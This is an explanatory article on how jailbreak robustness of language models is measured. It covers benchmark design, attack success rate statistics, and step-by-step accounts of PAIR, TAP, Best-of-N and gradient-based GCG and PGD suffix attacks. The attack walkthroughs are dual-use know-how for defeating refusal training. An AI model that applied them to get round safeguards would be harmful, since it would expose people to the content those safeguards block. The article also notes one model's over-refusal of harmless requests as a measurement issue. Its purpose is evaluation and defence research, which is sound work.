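# Black-box jailbreak benchmarks and white-box optimisation attacks as measures of language model robustness

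## What is a jailbreak, and how much of a model can an attacker see?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with malware or a weapon. Developers, academic researchers and government institutes all test for jailbreaks, because this training does not reliably produce refusals. Their tests fall into two broad types. A black-box benchmark sends prompts to the model, reads the replies and counts how many harmful requests the model answered. A white-box attack uses a copy of the model's internal numbers to compute a prompt that jailbreaks it. Both produce a percentage that people read as a measure of the model's robustness, but the two percentages often differ for the same model. Understanding why requires some idea of what a model computes and how much of that computation each kind of tester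 can see.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In an example from their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, the word after "so long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but a 12-word German sentence in the same book splits into 27 tokens.

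The model writes by repeating this prediction. It computes the probabilities, the software around it draws one token at random in proportion to them, and the model computes again on the text with that token added. The model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (mostly called weights) are set during training. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. As Jurafsky and Martin describe, a chat product silently puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of whatever the user types, and the model continues the combined text.

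A network trained only to predict internet text has no particular tendency to refuse anything, so developers add that tendency with further training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) names two common methods in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. One is fine-tuning on sample requests with exemplary answers. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the training adjusts the weights towards the kind they prefer. Both methods make the tokens that open a refusal very likely after a harmful request, and the tokens that open a helpful answer very unlikely.

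Even a very unlikely harmful answer can appear if a request is sent enough times, though. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. With one reply per request, they found no harmful answers. They then sent each request 100 times, with the same wording and an ordinary randomness setting, and a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Results from a small, old model are little guide to how often a current one would give harmful answers, but for models in general, a single refusal is one sample from a distribution of possible replies.

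A jailbreak changes a prompt to make a model more likely to fulfil a harmful request. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write this as a transformation T that turns a harmful request P into a new prompt T(P). The attacker sends T(P), and the jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfils P. The judge compares the reply with P because T may have made the request unrecognisable. Almost any change to the prompt can serve as T. NIST's list includes role-play, ciphers, translation into less common languages, and strings found by an optimisation algorithm.

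This definition excludes prompt injection and retraining a model until it stops refusing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which a third party tries to turn the system against its user, from a jailbreak, in which the user works against the developer's rules. Retraining is excluded because it changes the model's weights rather than its input.

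### Three levels of access

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where z stands for the logits. An attacker who sees the logits can notice that a change of wording raised the chance of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, even though the visible reply was the same refusal both times.

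A gradient lists, for each number that enters a calculation, how much a chosen output would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Computing it requires the model's weights, because the calculation works backwards through every layer of the network. An attacker can use the gradient as a hint about which parts of a prompt to change before trying any changes.

Nasr and colleagues sort attackers by how much of this they can get.

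With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture, the weights, the internal states and the gradient of any value in the network. The realistic case is someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware. A developer's own testers have the same access to a closed model. An outsider with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse, which is easier than searching for a jailbreak prompt. The main reason to study white-box attacks anyway, according to NIST, is that they test a system against the worst case.

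An attacker with black-box access plus logits, usually called grey-box access, can send inputs and see the scores or probabilities of possible next tokens, but not the model's weights or gradients. For example, a programmer might pay for an interface that returns log-probabilities alongside the text. A provider can remove this access by no longer returning these values. NIST lists this among the possible defences, but notes that such restrictions can also interfere with legitimate uses.

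An attacker whose black-box access is limited to generated text sees what any user of a chat app sees. Xu and colleagues find that most published attacks need no more access than this.

Sources define "grey-box" differently. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses it in the sense just given and runs one attack at each of the three levels. NIST applies the term to any partial knowledge, including that of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Readers can therefore learn little from a "grey-box" result unless they know what the attacker could see.

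### Static and adaptive attacks

Access describes how much an attacker can see of the target, which may be the model or the whole product around it. Whatever the level of access, an attack can be static or adaptive. A static attack is a fixed set of prompts written before the target was known, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target or its defence.

People often run the two distinctions together, and the official terminology does not help. NIST remarks that its definition of white-box attacks "encompasses the notion of adaptive attacks". The habit has an understandable origin. In the table of attacks that Xu and colleagues compiled, access and feedback from the target have separate columns, and all six of the white-box attacks need feedback. But the black-box attacks in the same table divide into some that need feedback and some that do not, and nothing prevents a person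 who holds the weights from ignoring them. All four combinations exist:

| | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A list of old jailbreak prompts, sent to a chat product | PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement): a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal |
| White-box | A fixed template, run on a downloaded model whose weights the attack never uses | GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient): an algorithm swaps the tokens of a suffix with the help of the target's gradients |

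The combination in the bottom-left cell is common in research, though it looks odd. Nguyen and colleagues ran three open-weight models themselves, so they could have computed gradients, but one of their eight attacks was a ready-made science-fiction template with a slot for the request, which required no gradients.

Attacks also differ in how much they adapt to the target. GCG fits its suffix to the target's weights, but an off-the-shelf run doesn't account for a separate filter that screens prompts. Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers who propose a defence, test it only with an unmodified, generic algorithm from an earlier paper, and report that the defence held. They define an adaptive attacker as someone who studies the defence and redesigns the attack around it. Such attacks got past all 12 defences in their study.

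An attacker can also transfer an attack by running GCG on an open model (the surrogate) and sending the finished suffix unchanged to a closed one (the target). This attack is white-box and adaptive for the surrogate but black-box and static for the target, so a report on it has to state the attacker's access to each model separately. NIST cites transfer as a reason why open weights matter for the security of closed systems.

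### What the attack success rate counts

The usual result of a test is an attack success rate, or ASR. The tester takes a list of harmful requests, called behaviours, allows the attack some budget, and has a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) label the replies. With n behaviours and at most K replies for each, the formula in Nguyen and colleagues amounts to

ASR = (1/n) × (number of behaviours with at least one reply, among the first K, that the judge labels harmful).

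Suppose a tester collects four replies to each of five behaviours, A to E, for 20 replies in all. The judge labels five replies as harmful: the third reply to A, three of the replies to C (including the first), and the last reply to D. Three of the five behaviours therefore produced at least one harmful reply, so the ASR is 60%, although only 25% of the replies were harmful. If the tester had stopped after one reply per behaviour, the ASR would have been 20%.

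The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but the metric is the share of goals for which at least one attack succeeded. The number of tries is part of the definition and has a large effect on the result. If each reply independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1%, that is 1% for a single try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392.

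The last number comes from a 2023 experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. In it, a method that varies a model's sampling settings scored 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. The new method could pick the best of 392 replies per behaviour, while GCG had only one, so the two percentages measure different things and don't show which attack is better.

### Why a measured rate is only a lower bound

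A developer wants to know what the most capable attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues define robustness by the result against the strongest possible attacker, with no cap on computing power. They do not consider a defence secure in any deep sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether a defence works, but it is less useful for comparing the resources needed to break two models that both break eventually. For that comparison, it helps to include the attacker's budget in the definition. Let V(B) be the share of behaviours for which some attack gets a harmful reply using at most B per behaviour in queries, computation, money or human time. V(B) is the model's vulnerability at that budget, and 1 − V(B) is its robustness.

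Nobody can compute V(B) directly, because it ranges over every possible attack. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such strings. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard GCG run tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 strings. Gradients make this sample much better informed than a random one, but almost all possible strings remain untested.

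Any attack that a tester runs within the budget is one of the attacks V(B) covers. Each behaviour it breaks counts towards V(B), and other attacks may break more, so ASR ≤ V(B) for any such attack. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability and an upper bound on robustness. The bound covers only the behaviours on the list, and it holds only if the attacks the judge marks as successful really succeeded, which is a large assumption.

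The gap can be wide even between close relatives. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two families of attack in many configurations against three models. They compared the best single configuration with the share of prompts that at least one configuration broke. The best one fell short by 18 to 33 percentage points. A tester who had tuned the attack carefully and reported the top score would still have missed that much, and all of it lay within reach of the same method with different settings. (Running every configuration costs more than running one, so the larger figure belongs to a larger budget.)

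A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. One harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, but an attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and the ASR alone doesn't show which. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what an actor with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find. Nasr and colleagues say that even the best test result for a defence is only a failure to prove it broken.

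For the same model and budget, V(B) must be at least as high for white-box attackers as for black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and do everything a black-box attacker can. Measured success rates can come out the other way. On Vicuna-7B, another small open model, Nguyen and colleagues found that GCG broke 17 of 50 behaviours, while persuasive rewordings of the requests, which need no access to the weights, broke all 50 according to the same judge. The budgets differed, and the language model that wrote the rewordings also judged the replies, so the exact gap may be unreliable. But if even half of those 50 successes are genuine, GCG's 34% was well below what an attacker with Vicuna's weights could achieve.

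## What does a black-box jailbreak benchmark measure?

A black-box jailbreak benchmark is a fixed set-up for measuring attack success rate, so that laboratories testing the same model can get comparable numbers. It has five parts: a list of behaviours, one or more attacks, a target with its settings, a judge, and a scoring rule that turns the judge's labels into a single figure. Before 2024, researchers mostly assembled their own set-ups. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different ones in earlier work and considered the results essentially incomparable across papers.

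### How each part moves the score

If a list of behaviours includes requests that models are willing to answer anyway, the ASR goes up without any jailbreaking. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 readily answered a question about marijuana edibles from an older list called MaliciousInstruct. They also counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench, another older list, so one topic makes up almost 5% of the score. Well-made requests also differ in difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues got considerably higher success rates on "contextual" behaviours, where the request comes with background material such as a profile of the intended victim.

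The choice of attacks matters at least as much. In a 2026 report, Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks, which spread the attempt over a conversation. The two ASRs differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. With multi-turn attacks, the ASR rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it fell by almost 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite, so multi-turn attacks aren't simply a stronger version of the same test.

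Benchmark results depend on the target's settings, which are easy to overlook. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Their results therefore apply to Gemini without the filter. Mazeika and colleagues found that another setting, reply length, could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only searched replies for certain phrases.

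Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, ran PAIR and GCG on the open model Vicuna-13B. With a safety classifier called Llama Guard as the judge, PAIR broke 88% of behaviours and GCG 56%. An overlapping team, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, reported the same two attacks on the same model with the same 100 behaviours and attack settings, but used the larger Llama-3-70B as the judge. PAIR scored 69% and GCG 80%. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed. Still, PAIR consults a judge during its search, and in the earlier paper that was the same Llama Guard that produced the final score, so PAIR could profit from its mistakes. (How often judges are wrong is a question of its own.)

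A benchmark's result can also depend on how the scores for individual replies are combined. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o and scored each reply from 0 to 1. The most effective jailbreak averaged 0.74, but taking the highest score for each request across all the jailbreaks gave an average of 0.95.

### Three designs from 2024

Much of current practice goes back to HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which differ in what their authors tried to standardise.

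| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510 (400 text, 110 with images) | 100, plus 100 harmless counterparts | 313 |
| Attacks in the original paper | 18 methods | 4 methods, with their prompts in a public repository | 37 jailbreaks |
| What the judge looks for | An attempt at the behaviour | A reply that fulfils the request | Specific and convincing help |
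| Score | Share of test prompts that succeed | Share of behaviours broken | Average usefulness, from 0 to 1 |

HarmBench is the broadest of the three. It bases its behaviours on a summary of four AI companies' usage policies and excludes requests that many people might make for good reasons. It also aims to include some requests where a model would provide something a search engine wouldn't. One author took 20 random requests from each of several lists, searched for answers for ten minutes per list, and found answers to 50% of the sampled AdvBench requests but none of HarmBench's contextual ones. To make results comparable, the benchmark fixes the reply length at 512 tokens and comes with its own trained judge.

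That judge counts an attempt as a success even if the content is wrong. A request for malware, for example, succeeds if the model writes a program clearly meant to be malware, even if the program doesn't run. The rule is intended to separate a model's willingness from its competence. That makes sense for testing refusals, but a high ASR can therefore include many useless answers.

JailbreakBench is much smaller, and its main contribution is openness. Anyone can download the prompts, replies and labels behind a result, and submitters must declare whether their attack is black-box, white-box or a transfer attack. The harmless counterparts to its harmful requests test whether models refuse too much. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks for descriptions of businesses that have illegally exploited donations. Llama-2-7B refused more than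 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%, so part of Llama 2's good record against jailbreaks may come from overcaution.

Chao and colleagues chose not to standardise the attacks in JailbreakBench, because an adaptive attack should differ for each defence. Entries on its leaderboard can therefore represent very different amounts of effort. Both JailbreakBench and HarmBench also have the target model pick its most likely token at every step, which makes the results easier to reproduce but misses harmful answers that appear only when someone sends the same request many times.

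StrongREJECT came out of a failed replication. An earlier paper had reported a 43% ASR against GPT-4 from merely translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark therefore scores each reply as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two are ratings that run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but rambles gets 0. One with 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for being convincing gets 0.625. The requests all have answers that a person with internet access could write up within an hour, so that a judge can tell a good reply from a bad one.

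Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They rewrote ordinary exam questions with the same 37 jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower its exam score the most. This is a good reason to measure usefulness, but under the combined score, a model too weak to help an attacker looks as robust as one that refuses. Souly and colleagues say that 313 prompts are too few for a definitive measure of a model's robustness.

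"Black-box" describes the attacks used in a particular run of a benchmark, and the same list of behaviours can be tested with black-box or white-box attacks. HarmBench's 18 methods include GCG and other white-box attacks, and JailbreakBench lists GCG next to PAIR. Hughes and colleagues took 159 plain requests from HarmBench and ran a new attack on them.

This mixing of parts has become common. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which users pick from 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges in a configuration file. Picking one of each gives 10,469 ways to score the same model. HarmBench also remains in use. Cisco names it among the widely used benchmarks, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes it as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, since developers can work on attacks and defences together.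 But a reader who sees "tested on HarmBench" now learns where the requests came from and little about how hard anyone tried to break the model.

### How the main black-box attacks work

The simplest attack is a fixed template. The tester pastes each behaviour into it, sends the result to the model and passes the reply to the judge. Some templates also translate or encode the request. Because the templates don't change, these attacks are easy to run and repeat, but also easy for a developer to block.

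PAIR replaces the human author of such prompts with a second language model, the attacker. For each behaviour, it works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the behaviour and instructions to obtain it from another model through logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play.
2. It writes a prompt, with a short assessment of how this one improves on the last.
3. The target receives the prompt in a fresh conversation and replies.
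4. A judge labels the reply. If it is a jailbreak, the search ends. Otherwise the prompt, reply and label go back to the attacker model, which tries again.

The attacker model has the whole conversation in its context, while the target receives each prompt in isolation. In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations of at most three rounds for each behaviour, a maximum of 90 queries. They generally got better results from many short conversations than from a few long ones.

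*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into an attack called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every remaining prompt. Before these reach the target, an evaluator model removes any that have drifted from the original request. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no pruning.

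The authors removed each change in turn to see which mattered. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full attack succeeded on 84% of 50 behaviours, with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching it succeeded on 48%, even though they repeated this version 40 times to make up for its smaller number of queries. Without the off-topic check it succeeded on 72% and needed an average of 55.4 queries. Discarding off-topic prompts can raise the success rate because only ten prompts are kept each round, and off-topic ones can crowd out useful ones.

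Best-of-N needs no attacker model. The algorithm alters the request at random by scrambling letters, changing capitals and swapping characters, then sends it to the target. If the judge finds no harmful reply, the algorithm tries again with a new altered copy, up to N times. Hughes and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the 159 requests when they sent each request once, unaltered. With 100 altered copies per request the figure was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. They checked the flagged replies by hand, but counted any relevant information as a success, even if incomplete.

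Part of Best-of-N's success comes from making many attempts, but altering the prompts also contributes a great deal. With 500 altered copies of each prompt, it broke 56% of the behaviours on GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for 500 unaltered copies. Yet successful prompts were unreliable, getting a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when sent again.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to predict the result of a larger budget from a smaller one. They fitted the curve −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ to their measurements, where a and b are constants for each model. For text prompts, the curve fitted to the first 1,000 samples predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the ASR follows a clean power law of this kind. Other researchers had reported a switch to faster, exponential improvement at large N, and the same paper suggests that this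 is an effect of finite datasets. This is plausible because any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that request is left, its small chance of success per try determines the rest of the curve. Extrapolating by a factor of ten seems to work reasonably well, but there is little reason to trust the curve much beyond that.

Another family of attacks uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker model. The attacker writes many prompts, the target replies, and a judge's scores serve as rewards. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring kinds of prompt more likely. In PAIR, by contrast, the attacker's weights never change, and it learns only from the current conversation. Training takes many queries, but the trained attacker can reuse what it has learned on new requests. The method needs only the target's text, although it requires full access to the attacker.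 Xu and colleagues list Auto-RT, a 2025 system, among the attacks that train their own red-teaming model. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning as one of their general techniques for getting past 12 defences.

Human red-teamers follow roughly the same loop as PAIR, except that a person reads the reply and decides what to try next. People can invent techniques that aren't in any library, but their results depend on who they are, how long they have and what they are paid, so a human test is hard to repeat exactly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that the group had jailbroken every model it had tried. More capable models held up better in a competition that FAR.AI ran with the company Gray Swan, but the speaker credits developers' effort and investment more than the models' intelligence. The claim about every model may be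 out of date, because FAR.AI's own public leaderboard, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), includes two current products that withstood every attack in the test.

### What the score estimates

A benchmark score estimates how often a target fails on requests like those in the list, against the techniques in the test and at the budget the tester allowed. How precise the estimate can be depends on the number of requests. If the n requests were a random sample, the 90% margin of error on the average score would be at most

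1.64 × √(0.25/n).

Souly and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 0.046 for their 313 prompts. For JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours it is about 0.08, so if two models both score near 50% there, a five-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

Researchers choose the requests because they are clear, distinct and against most companies' policies, so they aren't a random sample. A real attacker may want something obscure, or may split a project into steps that look harmless. The attacks aren't a random sample either, because they are the ones that somebody has invented and usually published. Adding requests reduces the margin of error, but it doesn't make the requests or the attacks more representative.

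A raw ASR also mixes up two kinds of failure. Some models answer harmful requests when anyone asks plainly, and others do so only under attack. The industry consortium MLCommons tries to separate these in its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, a draft version of which appeared in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, define a "Resilience Gap":

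Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack.

The plain requests are 1,200 public prompts from MLCommons in twelve hazard categories. If a model replies safely to 95% of them, and to 85% under attack, the gap is 10 points. A model that drops from 60% to 50% has the same gap but is far less safe, so the gap means little without the score on plain requests.

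MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports anonymous results for 39 systems, graded on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 35 of them received a lower grade than they did for plain requests, and six of those dropped two grades. None scored above Good, the middle grade. Since the attacks were well known, this is evidence that publicly available techniques still worked on most of these systems in late 2025.

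### Why scores go stale, and what benchmark makers do about it

Developers read the same papers as attackers, so a model's score on an old benchmark can improve much faster than its resistance to new attacks. This happens, for example, when published prompts end up in training data. Souly and colleagues found that GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B, and suggest that developers may have trained newer models against such suffixes. This evidence is indirect, since the suffixes may instead have failed because those models differ more from the ones used to compute them.

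HarmBench shows more directly how such training can affect a score. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to refuse while GCG was attacking it. GCG then succeeded on it 5.9% of the time, against 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust models in their comparison. The training helped against every attack they tried, but less so against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are very different from GCG's. Testing the model only with GCG would therefore have overestimated its general robustness. The JailbreakBench team hopes developers will train on its repository, which would be good for safety but would make the same prompts less useful for measuring it.

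Developers can also block a particular technique. In JailbreakBench, one popular template from a public website worked for 90% of behaviours on Vicuna and none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against it. But the template also failed completely on Llama 2, which refuses many harmless requests too, so a zero success rate doesn't prove that a developer blocked it. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack may stop working on newer versions of the same model family, and that benchmarks with few models and attacks risk giving outdated results.

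The third problem is saturation. If a template scores 0% on three models, we can't tell which is most robust. Very high scores cause the same problem. When Souly and colleagues took the best of their 37 jailbreaks for each request, all three of their targets scored between 0.95 and 0.99, although single jailbreaks had separated them clearly. Requests can also go out of date when companies change their rules. OpenAI, for instance, dropped its ban on military uses, so a refusal that was once correct may no longer be what the developer wants.

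Benchmark makers have tried several remedies. HarmBench sets aside 410 of its behaviours for testing and asks researchers not to tune on them, but the whole list is public, so compliance depends on the researchers' honesty. MLCommons keeps the official set for its ordinary safety benchmark hidden, but according to Goel and colleagues, its draft jailbreak benchmark takes its requests from the practice set and uses attacks that are already public. JailbreakBench instead relies on new submissions and periodic retests of closed models.

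In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published a different remedy, a classification of single-message attacks by how they manipulate the model, which it says is "not a Benchmark release". Each attack belongs to exactly one category, and testers generate several variants for each category with code that others can inspect. They can then replace outdated prompts each year without changing the categories. In the accompanying paper, MLCommons argues that organisations need results they can defend to auditors, and that a simple collection of adversarial prompts doesn't provide them.

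If a benchmark's prompts are private, outsiders can't check its results, which was one of the problems that JailbreakBench set out to solve. If the prompts are renewed, the new ones may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score may have nothing to do with the model. Testers could deal with this by running old and new prompts on the same models for a while. Attacks like PAIR and TAP write new prompts for each target, so a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed list, but can still train it against their typical style of persuasion. MLCommons recommends choosing attacks from documented mechanisms, so a benchmark built this way will miss a new technique until someone has described it, even if the prompts are renewed regularly.

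## How does a white-box optimisation attack work?

From the text of a refusal, an attacker can't tell whether a prompt nearly worked or was hopeless. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute how close it came, and then search for changes that bring it closer. The standard method is GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, that tends to look like gibberish. (The extra tokens can also go elsewhere in the prompt, for example in front of the request, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) treats their position as a further choice for the attacker.)

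### The token-forcing loss

The attacker first chooses an opening for the reply, in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. The loss measures how unlikely the model finds that opening. *Claudini* (2026), which compares more than 30 descendants of GCG, gives a formula that amounts to

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | C(x), t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to T.

Here x is the suffix, and t₁ to t_T are the T tokens of the chosen opening. C(x) is everything the model receives before it replies: the system prompt, the request, the suffix and the chat formatting. The term p(tᵢ | …) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token of the opening, given C(x) and the opening's earlier tokens. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so L(x) is the negative log-probability of the whole opening.

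Suppose the opening has ten tokens. If each has a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 6.9 and the model would write the opening roughly once in 1,000 tries. If each has a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.05 and the model would write it 35% of the time. One run of the model over the prompt and the opening together, called a forward pass, gives all ten probabilities, so the attacker doesn't have to sample any replies.

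The attack aims for an opening rather than a full harmful answer because a request usually has many possible answers, and the attacker would have to write one in advance. Zou and colleagues also wanted a suffix that would work for many requests. They relied on an earlier observation that a model which has begun to comply will often carry on. The opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise make an agreeable first word likely by changing the subject to something harmless. For this reason, they advise against forcing only the first word.

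### One step of GCG

The loss is easy to compute but hard to minimise, because tokens are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of a small change in a number, but a token can only be swapped for another token, not changed slightly.

GCG gets around this by writing the choice of token as numbers. For each position in the suffix, it uses a "one-hot" row with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Inside the network, each token is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. Multiplying the one-hot row by the table of embeddings gives the chosen token's embedding. The model's output stays the same, but the loss now depends on the entries in the row, which could in principle vary smoothly, so GCG can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry.

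In *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a derivation shows what these gradients estimate. If the current token has embedding e and the attacker replaces it with a token whose embedding is e′, then

change in loss ≈ g · (e′ − e),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, a single backward pass through the network provides this estimate for all 640,000 possible swaps. In the standard configuration, the rest of the step goes as follows:

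1. For each position, GCG makes a shortlist of the 256 tokens with the most promising gradients, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
2. It draws 512 candidates at random from the shortlists. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token changed.
3. It computes the true loss of every candidate with a forward pass.
4. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step starts from there.

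GCG replaces the current suffix even if all 512 candidates are worse, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows where the estimate can mislead. Let the current embedding be (1, 0) and the gradient (2, −1). Swapping to a token at (0, 1) has an estimated effect of 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. Swapping to a token at (−3, −2) has an estimated effect of −6, so GCG ranks it higher. But the second token is about three times as far away, and a straight-line estimate is only reliable close to the starting point. Xu and colleagues object that this ranking mixes up direction and distance. Their attack first selects tokens in the right direction and only then considers their distance.

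Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) give some direct evidence in *ADAPT* of how good the estimate is. They used GCG for a related task, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens, although the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The estimate is clearly noisy, though it may be better or worse for jailbreaks.

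GCG works despite this noise because it chooses the final swap by the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient, which takes less compute, and still chooses the swap by the true loss.

Spreading the 512 candidates across all positions also seems to matter a lot. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position first and tries all its candidates there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates and tried to make Llama 2 7B produce exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded for 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 3%.

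### How much of the space a run covers

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. A standard run of 500 steps tests 256,000 of these, or about one in 10⁸⁵. Even testing every one-token change to a single suffix would take 640,000 forward passes, more than the whole run.

The attacker needs only a suffix that works, not the best one, so the search is less hopeless than these numbers make it seem, though nobody knows how many working suffixes exist. Still, each run explores only a small part of the search space. It makes at most 500 swaps, or 25 per position on average, and each swap depends on which candidates GCG happened to draw.

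The result therefore depends partly on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated runs from the same starting text, the results typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. The choice of starting text also mattered, with text written by the model working better than random tokens in 62% of configurations.

An experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that GCG can miss suffixes that exist. They computed a separate suffix for each of 100 behaviours on Llama 2 7B and broke 56% of them. They also computed a single "universal" suffix by adding up the gradients and losses for 25 behaviours, bringing in new behaviours only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. This one suffix then broke 84% of 100 behaviours that it had not been optimised for. The two sets of behaviours were different, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, many of the separate runs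 probably failed on behaviours for which a working suffix was available. (Adding up losses over several models as well is a way to make suffixes that transfer.)

### Blending tokens, or doing without them

GCG uses gradients only to shortlist candidate tokens. A continuous relaxation uses them more directly by letting the attacker blend tokens, so the row for a position might be 0.6 of one token, 0.3 of another and 0.1 of a third. All the positions can then change at once, in small steps, as in ordinary gradient descent.

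An attacker can't type a blend of tokens, so they must eventually round each position to a single token. A blend that makes the chosen opening very likely may round to a suffix that doesn't. In Zou and colleagues' tests, two older relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, produced no exact matches with the target strings.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, got much better results by controlling the rounding error. After each gradient step, their method (PGD) adjusts every row so that its entries are non-negative and add up to 1, then concentrates the row on fewer tokens. In one example, this cut the possibilities at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. PGD also rounds the blend at every step, computes the true loss of the rounded suffix and keeps the best one so far. With 60 seconds of computing per request on Vicuna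 7B, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so the absolute figures are probably too high. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD was up to ten times faster than GCG.

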